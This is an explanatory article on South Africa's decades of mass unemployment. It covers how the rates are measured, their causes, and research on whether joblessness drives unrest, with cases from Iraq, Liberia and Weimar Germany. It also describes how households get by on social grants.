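# What societies with long-term mass unemployment show about social stability

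## What long-term mass unemployment is and how South Africa came to have it

Mass unemployment means that a large part of a country's workforce wants paid work and cannot find it. Most of the famous cases were fairly short. In the United States, the rate reached about 25% in 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, but war production had nearly eliminated unemployment by 1943. South Africa's rate has been around 25%, and usually higher, for most of the period since apartheid, its system of legally enforced racial segregation, ended in 1994. In the third quarter of 2026, the official rate was 33.7%.

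Despite long-term mass unemployment, South Africa still has its constitution and its elections, though it also has riots and one of the highest murder rates in the world. Its experience has become more relevant to outsiders because AI could leave a large share of people in richer countries permanently without work. South Africa is among the few places with decades of evidence on whether and how a society can stay stable in that situation, although its unemployment has quite different causes.

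### How the rates work

Statistics South Africa (Stats SA), the national statistics agency, sends interviewers to about 30,000 dwellings every quarter. Stats SA's *Quarterly Labour Force Survey, Quarter 2* (2026) defines a person aged 15 to 64 as employed if they did at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the week before the interview, or were temporarily away from a job or business. A person is unemployed if they did no such work that week but could have started then, and had looked for a job or tried to start a business in the four weeks before the interview. People with a job lined up for a later date also count as unemployed. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force. Most students and homemakers are in neither group, so they do not affect the official unemployment rate.

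The official unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force. For the third quarter of 2026 the government news agency, in SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026), gave 8.6 million unemployed and 16.8 million employed:

8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 16.8) = 8.6 ÷ 25.4 = 33.9%

The published figure is 33.7%, and the small gap comes from rounding the inputs.

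The broad unemployment rate also takes in people who want work but have stopped looking, or who are looking but cannot start at once. Stats SA calls them the potential labour force, and there were 4.6 million of them. They go on both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

(8.6 + 4.6) ÷ (25.4 + 4.6) = 13.2 ÷ 30.0 = 44.0%

Most of that extra group, 3.7 million people, are discouraged job-seekers. People count as discouraged if they want work, are available for it, and give one of three reasons for not looking: there are no jobs in their area, none fit their skills, or they have lost hope of finding any. The official unemployment rate excludes all of them (Kathrada, 2026, *South Africa's unemployment rate rises to 33.7% in third quarter*).

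The official unemployment rate can fall when people give up looking for work. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it fell from 33.2% to 32.7%, while the broad rate rose from 43.0% to 43.7% and employment fell slightly.

Structural unemployment is joblessness that persists even when the economy is doing well, because there are too few jobs that the unemployed could fill. Surveys don't measure it directly, so economists infer it from how long the unemployment rate stays high and how long individuals stay out of work. South Africa is an extreme case on both measures.

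### The record since 1994

The official unemployment rate was about a fifth of the labour force at the transition to democracy. It climbed to around 30% in the early 2000s, then fell to a little over a fifth by 2008 after several years of good economic growth. It then rose slowly until the COVID-19 pandemic, when it rose steeply, reaching a record 35.3% at the end of 2021. Stats SA has replaced its survey twice since 1994, so comparisons across the whole period are rough. The rate fell to 31.4% in the last quarter of 2025, which Mail & Guardian's *Unemployment rate eases but structural crisis deepens* (2026) described as the lowest in more than five years. It was back above 33% within six months.

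Small quarterly changes in the unemployment rate mean very little. Stats SA's published sampling error implies a margin of about 0.9 percentage points either side of the rate, so the difference between 33.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and 33.7% in the third could be sampling error. The level of unemployment matters more than these changes. Only about four in ten South Africans of working age have any paid work, even under the one-hour rule.

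Unemployment is highest among young people. The official rate for those aged 15 to 34 was 47.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or 5.0 million people. For those aged 15 to 24, the second-quarter counts give a rate of about 63%, but that rate covers only the labour force. Nearly three quarters of the age group are outside it, and many of those are still studying. The share who are neither working nor in education or training, 36.4%, is a better guide to how many are idle.

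In the second quarter of 2026, 6.6 million of the 8.5 million unemployed, or 77.9%, had been without work and looking for it for a year or more. These long-term unemployed alone were 26.2% of the labour force, a larger share than all the unemployed in Depression-era America. Some 3.8 million were "new entrants", which in labour statistics ordinarily means people who have never had a job. Only 2.6 million had worked at any time in the previous five years, so more than two thirds of the unemployed had either never worked or last worked more than five years earlier. Unlike people who have just been laid off, many of them have no lost wage or workplace to be angry about and no former colleagues to organise with.

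The long-term share has also grown, from 66.9% at the end of 2015 to 79.7% at the end of 2025, while the number of unemployed rose from 5.2 million to 7.8 million, according to Polity's *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%* (2026). An analyst quoted in EWN's *Jobs numbers improve, but rise in discouraged work seekers* (2026) took this as a sign that unemployment "is becoming structural", a diagnosis economists had already made twenty years earlier.

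### Why so many people have no work

Nearly every account of South Africa's mass unemployment starts with apartheid and where it forced people to live. The apartheid state kept most Black South Africans out of the cities except as labourers, settled them in townships on the urban edge, and assigned millions to rural "homelands" that had little industry. Many people still live where those laws put them or their parents. A job-seeker in a former homeland may be hours from the nearest employer, and a township resident can spend a good part of a low wage on getting to work. The provincial figures fit this account. In the second quarter of 2026, the official unemployment rate was 47.5% in the Eastern Cape, which contains two former homelands, and 19.5% in the Western Cape, which contains none. The gap by race is similar, with rates of 37.6% for Black Africans and about 10.5% for white and Indian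 or Asian South Africans taken together.

The apartheid state also deliberately gave Black children a worse education, and many of the schools they attended remain poor. In mid-2026 the unemployment rate was 12.4% for graduates and 39.2% for people who had not finished secondary school. For those who had finished secondary school but gone no further, it was about 36%, calculated from Stats SA's published counts, only about three points lower than for those who had dropped out. This suggests that getting more people through secondary school would not solve the problem by itself. Employers probably learn little from the certificate about what its holder can do, and there are probably also too few jobs at that level.

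Farms and mines once employed many workers with little education, but they now employ far fewer. Farmers mechanised and merged their holdings. The gold mines employed around half a million people in the late 1980s, then cut most of those jobs as the remaining ore became deeper and poorer. Many of the miners came from Lesotho, Mozambique and other neighbouring countries, so part of that loss fell outside South Africa. Agriculture and mining together now provide 1.4 million jobs, about 8% of the total. The new jobs were largely in services such as finance and retail, and the better ones required more schooling.

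The argument over wage-setting is the most political of these debates. In many industries, unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum wages in bodies called bargaining councils, and the labour minister can then extend the deal to firms that took no part. South Africa has also had a national minimum wage since 2019. Economists who stress this cause say that small or rural firms cannot afford the wages that large, productive firms agree to, so they hire fewer people or never open. On this view, employed union members gain at the expense of people without jobs. Their opponents reply that the councils cover only part of the workforce and that wages at the bottom are already very low. They add that lower pay would not move employers closer to the former homelands or fix the schools.

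Slow growth makes all of this worse. The economy grew by around 5% a year in the mid-2000s, and unemployment came down. Growth has been weak since then, partly because of years of power cuts, and output shrank by 0.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Those who put growth first can point to the mid-2000s as proof that unemployment falls when the economy grows faster, but even at the end of that boom more than one in five people in the labour force had no job.

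Finally, more people began to look for work. When the legal barriers fell, many Black South Africans, especially women, entered a labour market that had excluded them or offered them almost nothing. The working-age population has also kept growing. In the year to mid-2026 it rose by 488,000, while employment fell by 68,000.

The best-known attempt to combine these factors is *Why Has Unemployment Risen in the New South Africa?* (Banerjee, Galiani and colleagues, 2006), which examined whether the rise came from temporary shocks or structural change. Unemployment drifts back towards its old level after a shock such as a recession, whereas structural change raises the level to which it returns. Using data that followed the same individuals over time, Banerjee and colleagues judged structural change more important. In their 2008 version, they described a growing supply of workers meeting stagnant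 demand, with unemployment peaking between 2001 and 2003, and a widening skills gap between people with jobs and people without. They concluded that unemployment was near its equilibrium and "unlikely to self-correct without policy intervention".

The unemployment rate has not been below a fifth of the labour force since then, as one would expect if they were right, though a long run of poor growth could have produced much the same numbers. Few economists deny any of the causes outright, but they disagree about which one does most to keep unemployment high, and so about what to do. Economists who blame wage-setting want looser bargaining rules, while those who blame distance and schooling expect looser rules to make little difference.

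### Is the rate real?

In June 2025 Gerrie Fourie, then chief executive of Capitec, the country's largest bank by number of customers, said that the true unemployment rate was closer to 10% than to the official 32.9%. EWN's *Stats SA decries suggestions unemployment rate overstated after data questioned* (2025) reported his argument that Stats SA misclassifies or ignores informal traders in townships and villages. His claim carried weight because Capitec had 24 million customers and could see money moving through their accounts. The bank put the informal sector at nearly nine million people, according to Ryan's *SA Jobless 32.9%; Zim 8%* (2025).

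Within days, Risenga Maluleke, the head of Stats SA, defended the agency's methods in *Stats SA's numbers are open to contestation* (2025). In a later article, quoted in the Sunday Times' *Jobless crisis* (2025), he called the 10% figure "statistical fiction". His main point was that the official figures already include informal work. The labour force survey covers it, as does a separate survey of employers and the self-employed. Under the one-hour rule, a woman who sold fruit at a taxi rank on one morning of the week counts as employed, even if her stall is unregistered. In early July, a cabinet minister, Maluleke and senior officials from Stats SA and the Treasury met Fourie and the bank's managers to discuss the question.

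The arithmetic favours Stats SA. On the mid-2026 figures, a rate of 10% would mean about 2.5 million unemployed, so some six million of the 8.5 million people who told interviewers they had no work and were looking for it would have to have been working. Capitec's figure of nine million is 3.6 million higher than Stats SA's count of 5.4 million people in informal employment, a category that includes workers in private homes and in registered firms who lack basic benefits such as paid leave. Even if all 3.6 million missing workers had been recorded as unemployed, the corrected rate would be about 19%. If they were spread evenly among everyone without work, it would be about 26%. The rate falls to about 12%, close to Fourie's number, only if one starts from Stats SA's narrower count of 3.6 million people in unregistered businesses and assumes that all the workers missing from that count were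 recorded as unemployed.

The survey still has weaknesses. African Reviewer (2025) noted that people may hide paid work for fear of losing a social grant, the monthly cash payment on which many poor households rely. One household member may answer for another and not know about a few hours of casual trade. In Johannesburg, where such trade is common, only about 70% of the sampled households responded. The official rate could well be several percentage points too high, but it is hard to see how it could be three times too high. South Africa's informal economy is also small for a country at its income level, which is further evidence against such a large error.

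### Four meanings of stability

Whether a society with a third of its workforce unemployed is stable depends on the meaning of "stability", and people who argue about South Africa often use the word differently. It can refer to the survival of the constitutional order, meaning that the courts, parliament and basic law keep working and there is no coup or civil war. It can also refer to the level of political violence, which includes riots, assassinations and attacks that people carry out for political ends or to drive out certain groups. A third meaning is the level of everyday violence, such as murder, robbery and assault with no political aim. A fourth is orderly change of government, in which rulers who lose an election hand over power or agree to share it.

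A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. Its courts may function while thousands of people are murdered every year, and an autocracy may have quiet streets but no lawful way to remove its leaders.

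## Does joblessness cause unrest? Theories and cross-country studies

Governments and aid agencies often assume that people without work are more likely to turn violent. In 2006 Peter Chiarelli, an American general commanding troops in Iraq, argued that young men with jobs would be less likely to join the insurgency, and donors have paid for job schemes in war zones for the same reason. Researchers have tested the idea with attack records, data on captured fighters, old election returns and a few experiments. Most have found a weaker link than Chiarelli expected, and some have found the opposite relationship.

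### Five accounts of what jobless people do

The simplest theory is the grievance account, in which people without work blame the government and their anger leads them to protest, riot or support rebels. They can support rebels without fighting, by giving them money or keeping quiet when the police ask questions. If this is right, unrest should rise with unemployment, and a country where a third of the labour force has no work should be very unstable.

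Relative deprivation theory holds that people rebel when they get much less than they expected, or much less than others they see as their equals. The economist Albert Hirschman compared such people to drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, the drivers in the stationary lane are pleased at first, because they assume their turn is coming. If it never comes, they become furious. If the theory is right, the gap between groups should matter more than the overall unemployment rate, and jobless graduates should be more rebellious than people who never expected a good job.

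Economists tend to prefer an explanation that does not need anger at all. A man with a job gives up his wage if he goes off to fight, and a man without one gives up very little. This is the opportunity-cost account, which grew out of Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime. In its formal version, each potential fighter has a threshold wage above which he would rather work. If there are N such people, and F(w) is the share of them whose threshold lies at or below the going wage w, then

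number of fighters = N × (1 − F(w))

Suppose 1,000 people might become fighters, and 70% of them would rather work at the going wage. The other 300 fight. If the wage falls until only half of the 1,000 would rather work, 500 fight. Unemployment matters because wages tend to be low where jobs are scarce. The argument also depends on assumptions that people rarely state: that nobody can hold a job and fight at the same time, that fighting takes little skill, and that armed groups are short of recruits. If a group already has more volunteers than guns, higher unemployment will make no difference to it.

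The mobilisation account holds that protest depends on somebody calling the meeting, paying for the buses and persuading people that others will turn up. Workers have unions and can hurt an employer by striking. Unemployed people have neither advantage, so they should protest less than workers do, and when they do protest, somebody else will usually have organised it. Cramer (2010), in *Unemployment and Participation in Violence*, a review for the World Bank, gives an example from Ahmedabad, a former manufacturing centre in western India. As industry declined, workers lost the trade unions that had built solidarity among them, and Hindu nationalist politicians then found it easy to recruit people for attacks on Muslims.

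Finally, long joblessness may wear people down. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. If such resignation is typical, places with long-term unemployment should have less unrest and lower voter turnout than others.

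The five accounts are compatible. A young man may be angry and have nothing to lose, but still stay at home because nobody has organised anything.

### Unemployment and insurgent attacks

The best-known statistical test is *Do Working Men Rebel* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009), which matched military records of attacks with unemployment surveys from the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. The Iraq data cover about 148,500 attacks on coalition and government targets from 2004 to 2007, and unemployment rates for 104 districts at three points in that period. The Philippine data cover 78 provinces over eight years, and the Afghan data cover 363 districts in 2008 and 2009.

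Districts differ in religion, terrain and much else that affects violence, so a simple comparison of one with another could mislead. The researchers therefore compared each district with itself at different times:

attacks per 1,000 people = the district's usual level + β × unemployment rate + an effect for the period + error

In Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines, higher unemployment went with fewer insurgent attacks, the opposite of what we would expect if unemployment fed an insurgency. In Iraq, a rise of one percentage point in a district's unemployment rate was associated with about 0.007 fewer attacks per 1,000 people per quarter, or roughly 3% of the average. (The paper's text gives a drop about a hundred times larger, which does not match its own regression results.) In Afghanistan, the drop was about 1% of the average. The Iraqi and Afghan estimates are weak on their own, and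 the true effect in either country could be zero. The Philippine estimate is firmer. The three results are stronger evidence together, because they would be very unlikely to all be negative if unemployment raised the number of attacks in all three countries. Unemployment had no clear relationship with attacks that killed civilians.

The reason attacks fell is less obvious. Checkpoints and blast walls may have stopped insurgents but also restricted local trade, which would have raised unemployment. Informants short of money may have sold information for less. Or insurgents may have fought hardest over prosperous places because those were worth controlling.

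To narrow down the explanations, Berman and colleagues looked at the share of attacks that killed no civilians, which averaged about 92% in Iraq. Insurgents generally tried to spare civilians, so a fall in this share suggests that they were under pressure and choosing clumsier methods. In crowded Iraqi districts, the share fell when unemployment rose. This fits both the checkpoint and cheap-information explanations but not the grievance explanation, under which angry jobless residents would have told soldiers less and insurgents would have faced less pressure.

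This does not mean that creating jobs causes attacks. Unemployment may push some men towards fighting even if checkpoints or informants have a larger effect. All three countries also had armed groups that were already recruiting, whereas South Africa has no insurgency to join.

Other evidence, however, supports the opportunity-cost account. In rural Colombia, insurgent violence fell when the prices of farm products rose. In Brazil, poor rural people occupied more large estates after economic shocks, especially where land ownership was most unequal. But these findings concern income, which can fall substantially without anyone becoming unemployed.

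A contrary result on unemployment itself comes from Rwanda, where Hutu extremists organised the killing of the Tutsi minority in 1994. According to *Local Economic Conditions and Participation in the Rwandan Genocide*, more Hutu took part in places where more Hutu were unemployed, and in places where Hutu were better educated. There were signs that participation was higher where both were true than where only one was, as one would expect if relative deprivation matters. But the Rwandan government was behind the killing, so those who joined in were obeying the authorities rather than rebelling against them.

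### Who the fighters were

Comparisons between countries provide even weaker evidence, mainly because the data are so poor. When Cramer wrote, only eight African countries could derive an unemployment rate from a national survey. Sudan, Mozambique, Liberia and Somalia, which had all had major wars, had no employment data at all. Some early economic models of civil war used average years of schooling as a stand-in for unemployment, but it is a poor one because educated people led several insurgencies, including those in Nepal and Sri Lanka. Where unemployment figures existed, they showed no consistent pattern. In the five years before fighting began, unemployment rose in Egypt and Algeria and fell in Macedonia and Thailand.

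Studies of youth populations have the same weakness. Political scientists such as Henrik Urdal have argued that countries with an unusually large share of young adults, a "youth bulge", run a higher risk of armed conflict, particularly when the economy is doing badly. This is usually explained by high unemployment among the young. But hardly any developing country had reliable figures on youth unemployment, so researchers mostly assumed it was high rather than measuring it.

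This research is also hard to apply to South Africa, because millions of people there have no work at all, unlike in most of the countries studied. In most poor countries, the state pays nothing to people without jobs, so they take irregular, badly paid work rather than go hungry, and few are officially unemployed.

Records of individual fighters are more informative than national averages. Colombian court records on members of the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army, showed that 57% had been working before they joined, and many of these had earned more than the national average. The Colombian army also captured a laptop with details of 195 fighters from one FARC unit. The 185 entries that included the person's previous occupation were all for people who had been employed or were housewives. The FARC generally paid no salaries, so recruits with jobs gave up their wages to join. The opportunity-cost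 account does not easily explain this. Some recruits wanted status or excitement, and others wanted to get away from farm labour or their families.

Of more than 10,000 people suspected of taking part in Sri Lanka's armed youth uprising of 1971, only 17.5% had been formally unemployed. But more than nine in ten had been unemployed, underemployed or in badly paid work, and most belonged to the first generation to get free schooling after independence. They had expected much better jobs than they got. Cramer concluded that demeaning or exploitative work does at least as much as unemployment to drive people into armed groups.

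Northern Ireland's overall unemployment rate hid a large gap between Catholics and Protestants. In 1981 the rate was 30.2% for Catholic men and 12.4% for Protestant men. Early studies used the overall rate to look for a link with violence by Republicans, the mainly Catholic militants who wanted to leave the United Kingdom. They found either no link or less violence when unemployment was higher. When the political scientist James Honaker estimated the two rates separately, he found that Republicans killed more civilians as the gap widened. An increase of 0.25 in the ratio of the Catholic rate to the Protestant rate went with about one extra killing every three weeks. This supports the relative deprivation account, but it doesn't show that the killers were unemployed, because Catholics with jobs may have been just as angry about discrimination.

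Unemployment has a clearer connection with domestic violence. In Bangalore, in southern India, researchers interviewed the same women several times. Women whose husbands had trouble finding or keeping a job at one interview were more than twice as likely to experience violence by the next. The odds were also 80% higher for women who had just started work. A wife's wage should have helped if lack of money were the only cause, so the husbands' loss of standing as breadwinners probably matters too. Studies of crime in general often link unemployment to more theft but not to more violent crime. Unemployment could therefore increase domestic violence, much of which is never reported to the police, even in a country with little political violence.

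### Experiments with high-risk men

Researchers can use a lottery to answer some questions that surveys can't, because the people who get help are similar at the start to those who don't. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion*, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied a programme that offered former fighters in Liberia farm training, counselling, and tools and supplies to get started. Many of the men were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. Fourteen months after the programme ended, those who had accepted were doing more farm work, earning more from it and spending fewer hours on illicit work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a war that had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

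Some of the men did not get their supplies and expected a later cash payment instead. They cut back on illicit and mercenary work the most. Training without supplies or money seems to have done little. The men appear to have stayed away from the war mostly because they did not want to lose income they still expected to receive.

In a later experiment in Monrovia, Liberia, Blattman and other researchers worked with 999 men, many of whom lived partly from theft and drug dealing. They offered some men eight weeks of group therapy, some a $200 grant, some both and some neither. A year later, only the men who had received both were committing clearly fewer crimes.

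The farming experiment is the best evidence for the opportunity-cost account, but it seems to contradict the study of the three wars. They can both be right, because an individual may respond to a better wage while the number of attacks in his district depends mostly on soldiers, informants and commanders. The Liberian men were also unusual because they had fought before and could join a nearby war for pay, an offer few unemployed South Africans get.

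### How unemployed Germans voted

People who worry about mass unemployment often cite the fall of Germany's Weimar Republic. The Nazi share of eligible voters rose from less than 3% in December 1924 to 31.1% in July 1932, as unemployment soared. But King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that the unemployed were less likely than other Germans to vote for the Nazis.

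German ballots were secret, so historians have only the vote totals for each place. Even if places with high unemployment had many Nazi voters, those votes could have come from people with jobs. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group data like this is called the ecological fallacy. Anyone who compares unemployment and riots across countries can make the same mistake.

The totals limit how many people in each group could have voted Nazi. If a district had 247 domestic workers and 635 Nazi voters, then between 0 and 247 of the domestic workers voted Nazi. That range is almost uninformative, but the limits are much tighter in other districts. King and colleagues calculated the limits for 681 districts, then used a statistical model to find the most likely figures within them. They did this separately for mainly Protestant and mainly Catholic areas with low, medium and high unemployment.

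They found that unemployed voters turned mainly to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also to the Social Democrats, because both parties offered them more than the Nazis did. The strongest swing to the Nazis came from a group the researchers call the working poor: shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, domestic workers and people helping in a family business. The slump had cut their incomes, but they were unlikely to lose their jobs, and the Nazi promises to protect private property and small business appealed to them. The researchers estimate that nearly all self-employed voters in Protestant areas with high unemployment backed the Nazis in July 1932. In many Catholic areas, domestic workers stayed loyal to the Catholic Centre Party.

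These figures are uncertain because the model has to estimate 30 numbers for each area from 11 known totals, and the occupational data come from a single census in 1933. The model's estimates show strong support for the Social Democrats and the Centre Party among the self-employed in Catholic areas with high unemployment, which the researchers could not explain. Voting figures also don't show who fought in the streets, and both the Nazi stormtroopers and the Communist fighting leagues had many unemployed members.

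Still, if the main finding is right, mass unemployment can help destroy a constitution even if the unemployed neither revolt nor vote for the party that destroys it. Towns hit harder by the collapse of a big bank in 1931 swung further to the Nazis, but many of the extra votes may have come from shopkeepers whose customers had run out of money. The United States also had mass unemployment in those years but kept its constitution. Political scientists have attributed the difference to Americans' faith that hard work would eventually pay off and to flaws in the Weimar constitution that the American one did not share.

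### Sudden and lasting joblessness

Nearly all of this research is about unemployment that rises or falls, whereas in South Africa it has stayed high for decades. Berman and colleagues compared each district with its own past, so they could not have learned anything about the effect of unemployment from a district where 40% of people were unemployed throughout. Comparing districts with one another makes it possible to include such places, but then all the other differences between districts can affect the result. In Afghanistan, the two methods gave different results. Districts with higher unemployment had slightly more attacks than other districts, but when unemployment rose within a district, attacks fell.

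The five accounts also differ on whether sudden job loss or long-term joblessness is more likely to cause unrest. The relative deprivation and mobilisation accounts both suggest it is sudden job loss, because people who have just lost their jobs can compare their lives with last year's, still know their old colleagues, and may have a particular employer or minister to blame. The resignation account suggests the same, since resignation takes time to set in. The opportunity-cost account suggests that long-term joblessness is more dangerous. If the prospect of future income kept Liberian men out of a war, people who never expect to earn a wage have the least reason to stay peaceful.

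There is little direct evidence on whether people soon get used to hardship. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, a study of elections in many countries between the wars, links far-right voting to longer-term economic conditions, not just to a slump of a year or two. That counts against the idea that people adapt quickly. But even in a long slump, voters could remember better times, while most unemployed South Africans have no recent job to look back on.

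### Moeletsi Mbeki's forecast

In February 2011, a few weeks after protesters in Tunisia drove out their president, the South African businessman and commentator Moeletsi Mbeki predicted that South Africa would have its own "Tunisia Day" in 2020, give or take a couple of years. According to Pambazuka News' *South Africa* (2011), he thought that the government used welfare spending to keep poor Black South Africans quiet and win their votes, and that it would be unable to afford this spending by then. He linked the date to China's demand for South African minerals, which he expected to weaken at about that time.

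The governing African National Congress (ANC) rejected the forecast. Its youth league, in Politicsweb's *Moeletsi Mbeki a prophet of doom*, called it bizarre and said people might revolt against white capitalists but not against the ANC. Moeletsi Mbeki's brother Thabo, a former president, gave a similar warning in 2022, saying that poverty, bad government and lawlessness could lead to a South African version of the Arab Spring, according to This Is Africa.

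Moeletsi Mbeki's prediction of revolt is unusually easy to check because it came with a date. With the margin he allowed, the uprising should have come between about 2018 and 2022. Deadly riots broke out in July 2021 after the jailing of former president Jacob Zuma, and unemployment reached a record at the end of that year, but no popular revolt brought down the government. *Dangerous elites* (Chipkin, Vidojevic and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, found that there had been no mass uprising of the poor. It also found no strong correlation between protest and changes in unemployment, and attributed much of the protest to power struggles inside the ANC.

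This counts against the simple grievance account, because unemployment had been very high for a quarter of a century and was still rising. Mbeki's argument was more specific: he expected people to revolt when the social grants ran out. The grants did not run out, and in 2020 the government added the SRD grant, a monthly payment to working-age adults with almost no income. Mbeki was therefore wrong about the grants, but nobody knows what South Africans would do if the state stopped paying them.

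## How people live without wages: household surveys and fieldwork

South Africa's unemployment insurance pays only people who recently lost a formal job, and only for about a year, so most of the unemployed get nothing from it. Until 2020, healthy adults of working age could not get a social grant for themselves either. Most jobless people got through decades of unemployment by living with somebody who had a wage or a grant.

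### Where the money comes from

Stats SA's *General Household Survey, 2025* covered 20,095 households. About 62% had income from a wage or salary and 51% from a social grant, and many had both. Wages were the largest source of income for 54.3% of households and grants for 23.4%. Another 8.6% lived mainly on remittances, or money from relatives living elsewhere. Most of the rest relied on private pensions, rent, farming or a small business.

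About 38% of households therefore had no wage at all, and the same figures limit how many of these can have lived mainly on grants. Since 62.1% had a wage but only 54.3% lived mainly on wages, 7.8% had a wage and got more from something else. If grants were the main income of that entire 7.8%, then

23.4 − 7.8 = 15.6

and 15.6% of all households had no wage and lived mainly on grants. That is 41% of the homes without a wage. If grants were the main income of none of the 7.8%, the share is 62%. The true figure lies somewhere between 41% and 62%, and the other homes without a wage depended on relatives, savings or trade. Some of them did have a worker, because a street trader's takings count as business income.

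Casual work probably matters more than these answers suggest. A man who unloads a truck twice a month may not think of it as income or want to mention it to an official.

Households depend most on grants where jobs are scarcest. Grants were the main income of 39.4% of households in the Eastern Cape, while 68.2% of those in the Western Cape lived mainly on wages. Nationally, the share living mainly on grants rose from 20.4% in 2019 to 28.8% in 2020, when the pandemic destroyed jobs and the government introduced the SRD grant. The share has since fallen but remains above its 2019 level.

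Few South Africans can fall back on a family farm, as many people do elsewhere in Africa. Only 18.1% of households grew crops or kept animals, most of them to supplement the food they bought. In Limpopo, a largely rural northern province, 37.2% of households farmed and only 6.1% said they had too little food. But nearly as many households farmed in the Eastern Cape, and 30.8% of households there said they had too little, so growing food is not enough by itself to prevent shortages.

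The share of South Africans who experienced hunger fell from 29.3% in 2002 to 11.1% in 2019, then rose to 14.7% in 2025. Hunger was about half as common in 2025 as in 2002, although the official unemployment rate was around 30% or higher in both years.

### One household's month

In this example, a grandmother lives with her unemployed son, her unemployed daughter and the daughter's eight-year-old child. Solly Molayi, a senior official at Stats SA, described a similar family in a radio interview reported by Newsnote. The son has applied for the SRD grant without success. The Department of Social Development's *Increase in Respect of Social Grants* (2026) gives the grant amounts for the grandmother and the child, and SAnews' *Social grants to increase* (2026) gives the SRD amount.

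| Person | Source of income | Rand a month |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | Old-age grant, usually called a pension | 2,400 |
| Child | Child support grant | 580 |
| Daughter | SRD grant | 370 |
| Son | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3,350** |

The food poverty line is Stats SA's estimate of what one person must spend to get enough energy from food. Business Report (2026) gave it as R777 a month. For four people that comes to R3,108, which leaves R242 for electricity, soap, school costs, airtime and taxi fares, including fares to look for work. Real families in this position usually buy less food than this, or borrow.

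The grandmother brings in 72% of the money. If she dies, the other three have R950 in total, or about R317 each, which is well under half of the food poverty line. The daughter could not live alone on her grant either. The newspaper Daily Maverick tracks the price of 14 basic foods that a person might buy with the SRD grant. *R20 Sugar Saving Highlights SA's Food Affordability Crisis As Grants Fall Short* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that they cost R388.86 in September 2026.

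The budget is also getting tighter. allAfrica's *The Groceries Families Buy First Now Cost Nearly R154 More* (2026) reported that the foods poor families buy first, such as maize meal, rice and frozen chicken, cost 5.4% more in November 2026 than a year earlier. In April, the old-age grant rose by 3.4% and the child support grant by 3.6%, while the SRD grant did not rise.

A minimum-wage job can leave a four-person household with little money for food. TimesLIVE's *Report finds South Africa’s minimum wage inadequate for basic needs* (2026) put the wage at about R4,606 a month, or R1,151.60 for each member of such a household. Business Report noted that electricity and transport can take up to 59.2% of a worker's wage. At that upper limit, about R470 per person would remain for food and everything else. A pensioner doesn't have to pay to travel to work, so a household with a pension can end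 up with more to eat than one with a badly paid job.

### Moving in with an income

Economists were long puzzled that so many people could stay unemployed for years with no benefits, when in theory they should have taken any work at any wage. In *Surviving Unemployment Without State Support*, Klasen and Woolard (2009) used household surveys from 1993 to 2006, before the SRD grant existed, and found that unemployed people survived largely by changing whom they lived with.

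Young people without work put off setting up their own homes, in some cases for decades. Others who had already left home gave up their own households and moved in with parents, other relatives or friends. Households with an old-age pension were especially likely to take in someone unemployed. It is hard to tell from surveys how much of this is due to the pension, since some adults move in with an ageing parent to provide care.

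Klasen and Woolard found that supporting unemployed relatives pulled many households into poverty. Relying on a relative's pension could also make the unemployed less likely to find work, because that relative often lived in a rural area far from any employer. Some unemployed people had no relative to support them, and they were poorer than those who did.

Workers also bear the cost of supporting relatives. Among Black South African workers, one wage typically supports 3.9 people, according to TimesLIVE. Many South Africans call these obligations "black tax", and like a tax, they can increase when a worker gets a raise, because relatives may ask for more. A young nurse or clerk who supports a brother, two cousins and a mother has little left to save for a house or a business.

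The sociologist Sarah Mosoetsa studied households in KwaZulu-Natal townships where clothing and shoe factories had closed. Her book *Eating from One Pot* (2011) describes household members cooperating but also quarrelling over money. Much of the burden fell on older women, whose pensions kept the others fed.

An unemployed man who relies on his mother for meals can lose that support if he brings the police to her door. Family support may therefore restrain some unemployed people much as a wage would, although no one can tell this from a household survey. This matters for the opportunity-cost account of unrest, in which a person with no wage has little to lose by fighting. Family support may also move some of the conflict into the home, where the police and reporters are less likely to notice it.

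### Why so few people work for themselves

In most middle-income countries, people who cannot find a job create one, for example by selling cooked food or mending phones. In South Africa far fewer people do this. In 2021 the World Bank counted 10% of South African jobs as self-employment, compared with about 30% in most upper-middle-income economies, as Quartz reported.

*Supply-Side Economics of a Good Type* (Asmal, Bhorat and colleagues, 2024) describes the puzzle using 100 people in the labour force. It uses a broader definition of informal work, which covers everyone who works without a wage or salary.

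| | Wage jobs | Informal work | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average middle-income country | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| South Africa | 50 | 16 | 34 |

On these figures, South Africa has slightly more wage jobs than one would expect. Between 1990 and 2020, each 1% of economic growth went with about 0.14% more employment, just below the median for all countries. But South Africa lacks informal work. Its cities had far fewer people working in informal shops, food stalls, transport and building than those of Mexico, which had a similar income per person in 2018.

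Asmal and colleagues estimated what would have happened in 2019 if informal work had been as common as would be expected at South Africa's income level. It would have employed 26% of adults instead of 18%, and they say unemployment would have been about 7% of the labour force instead of 26%. That 7% looks too low, because the unemployed were 15% of adults. Even if all the extra informal workers had come from among them, 7% of adults would still have been unemployed, which is about 12% of the labour force and less than half the actual rate.

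One possible cause is apartheid, under which the state kept Black traders out of city centres and limited the kinds of business they could run in townships. A 1991 law removed most of the remaining restrictions. If the bans alone explained the gap, it should have narrowed afterwards, but Asmal and colleagues found that it had persisted since at least 2000. The bans may still have an effect, because people often learn to trade from parents who had a shop or a stall, and apartheid left few Black families with either.

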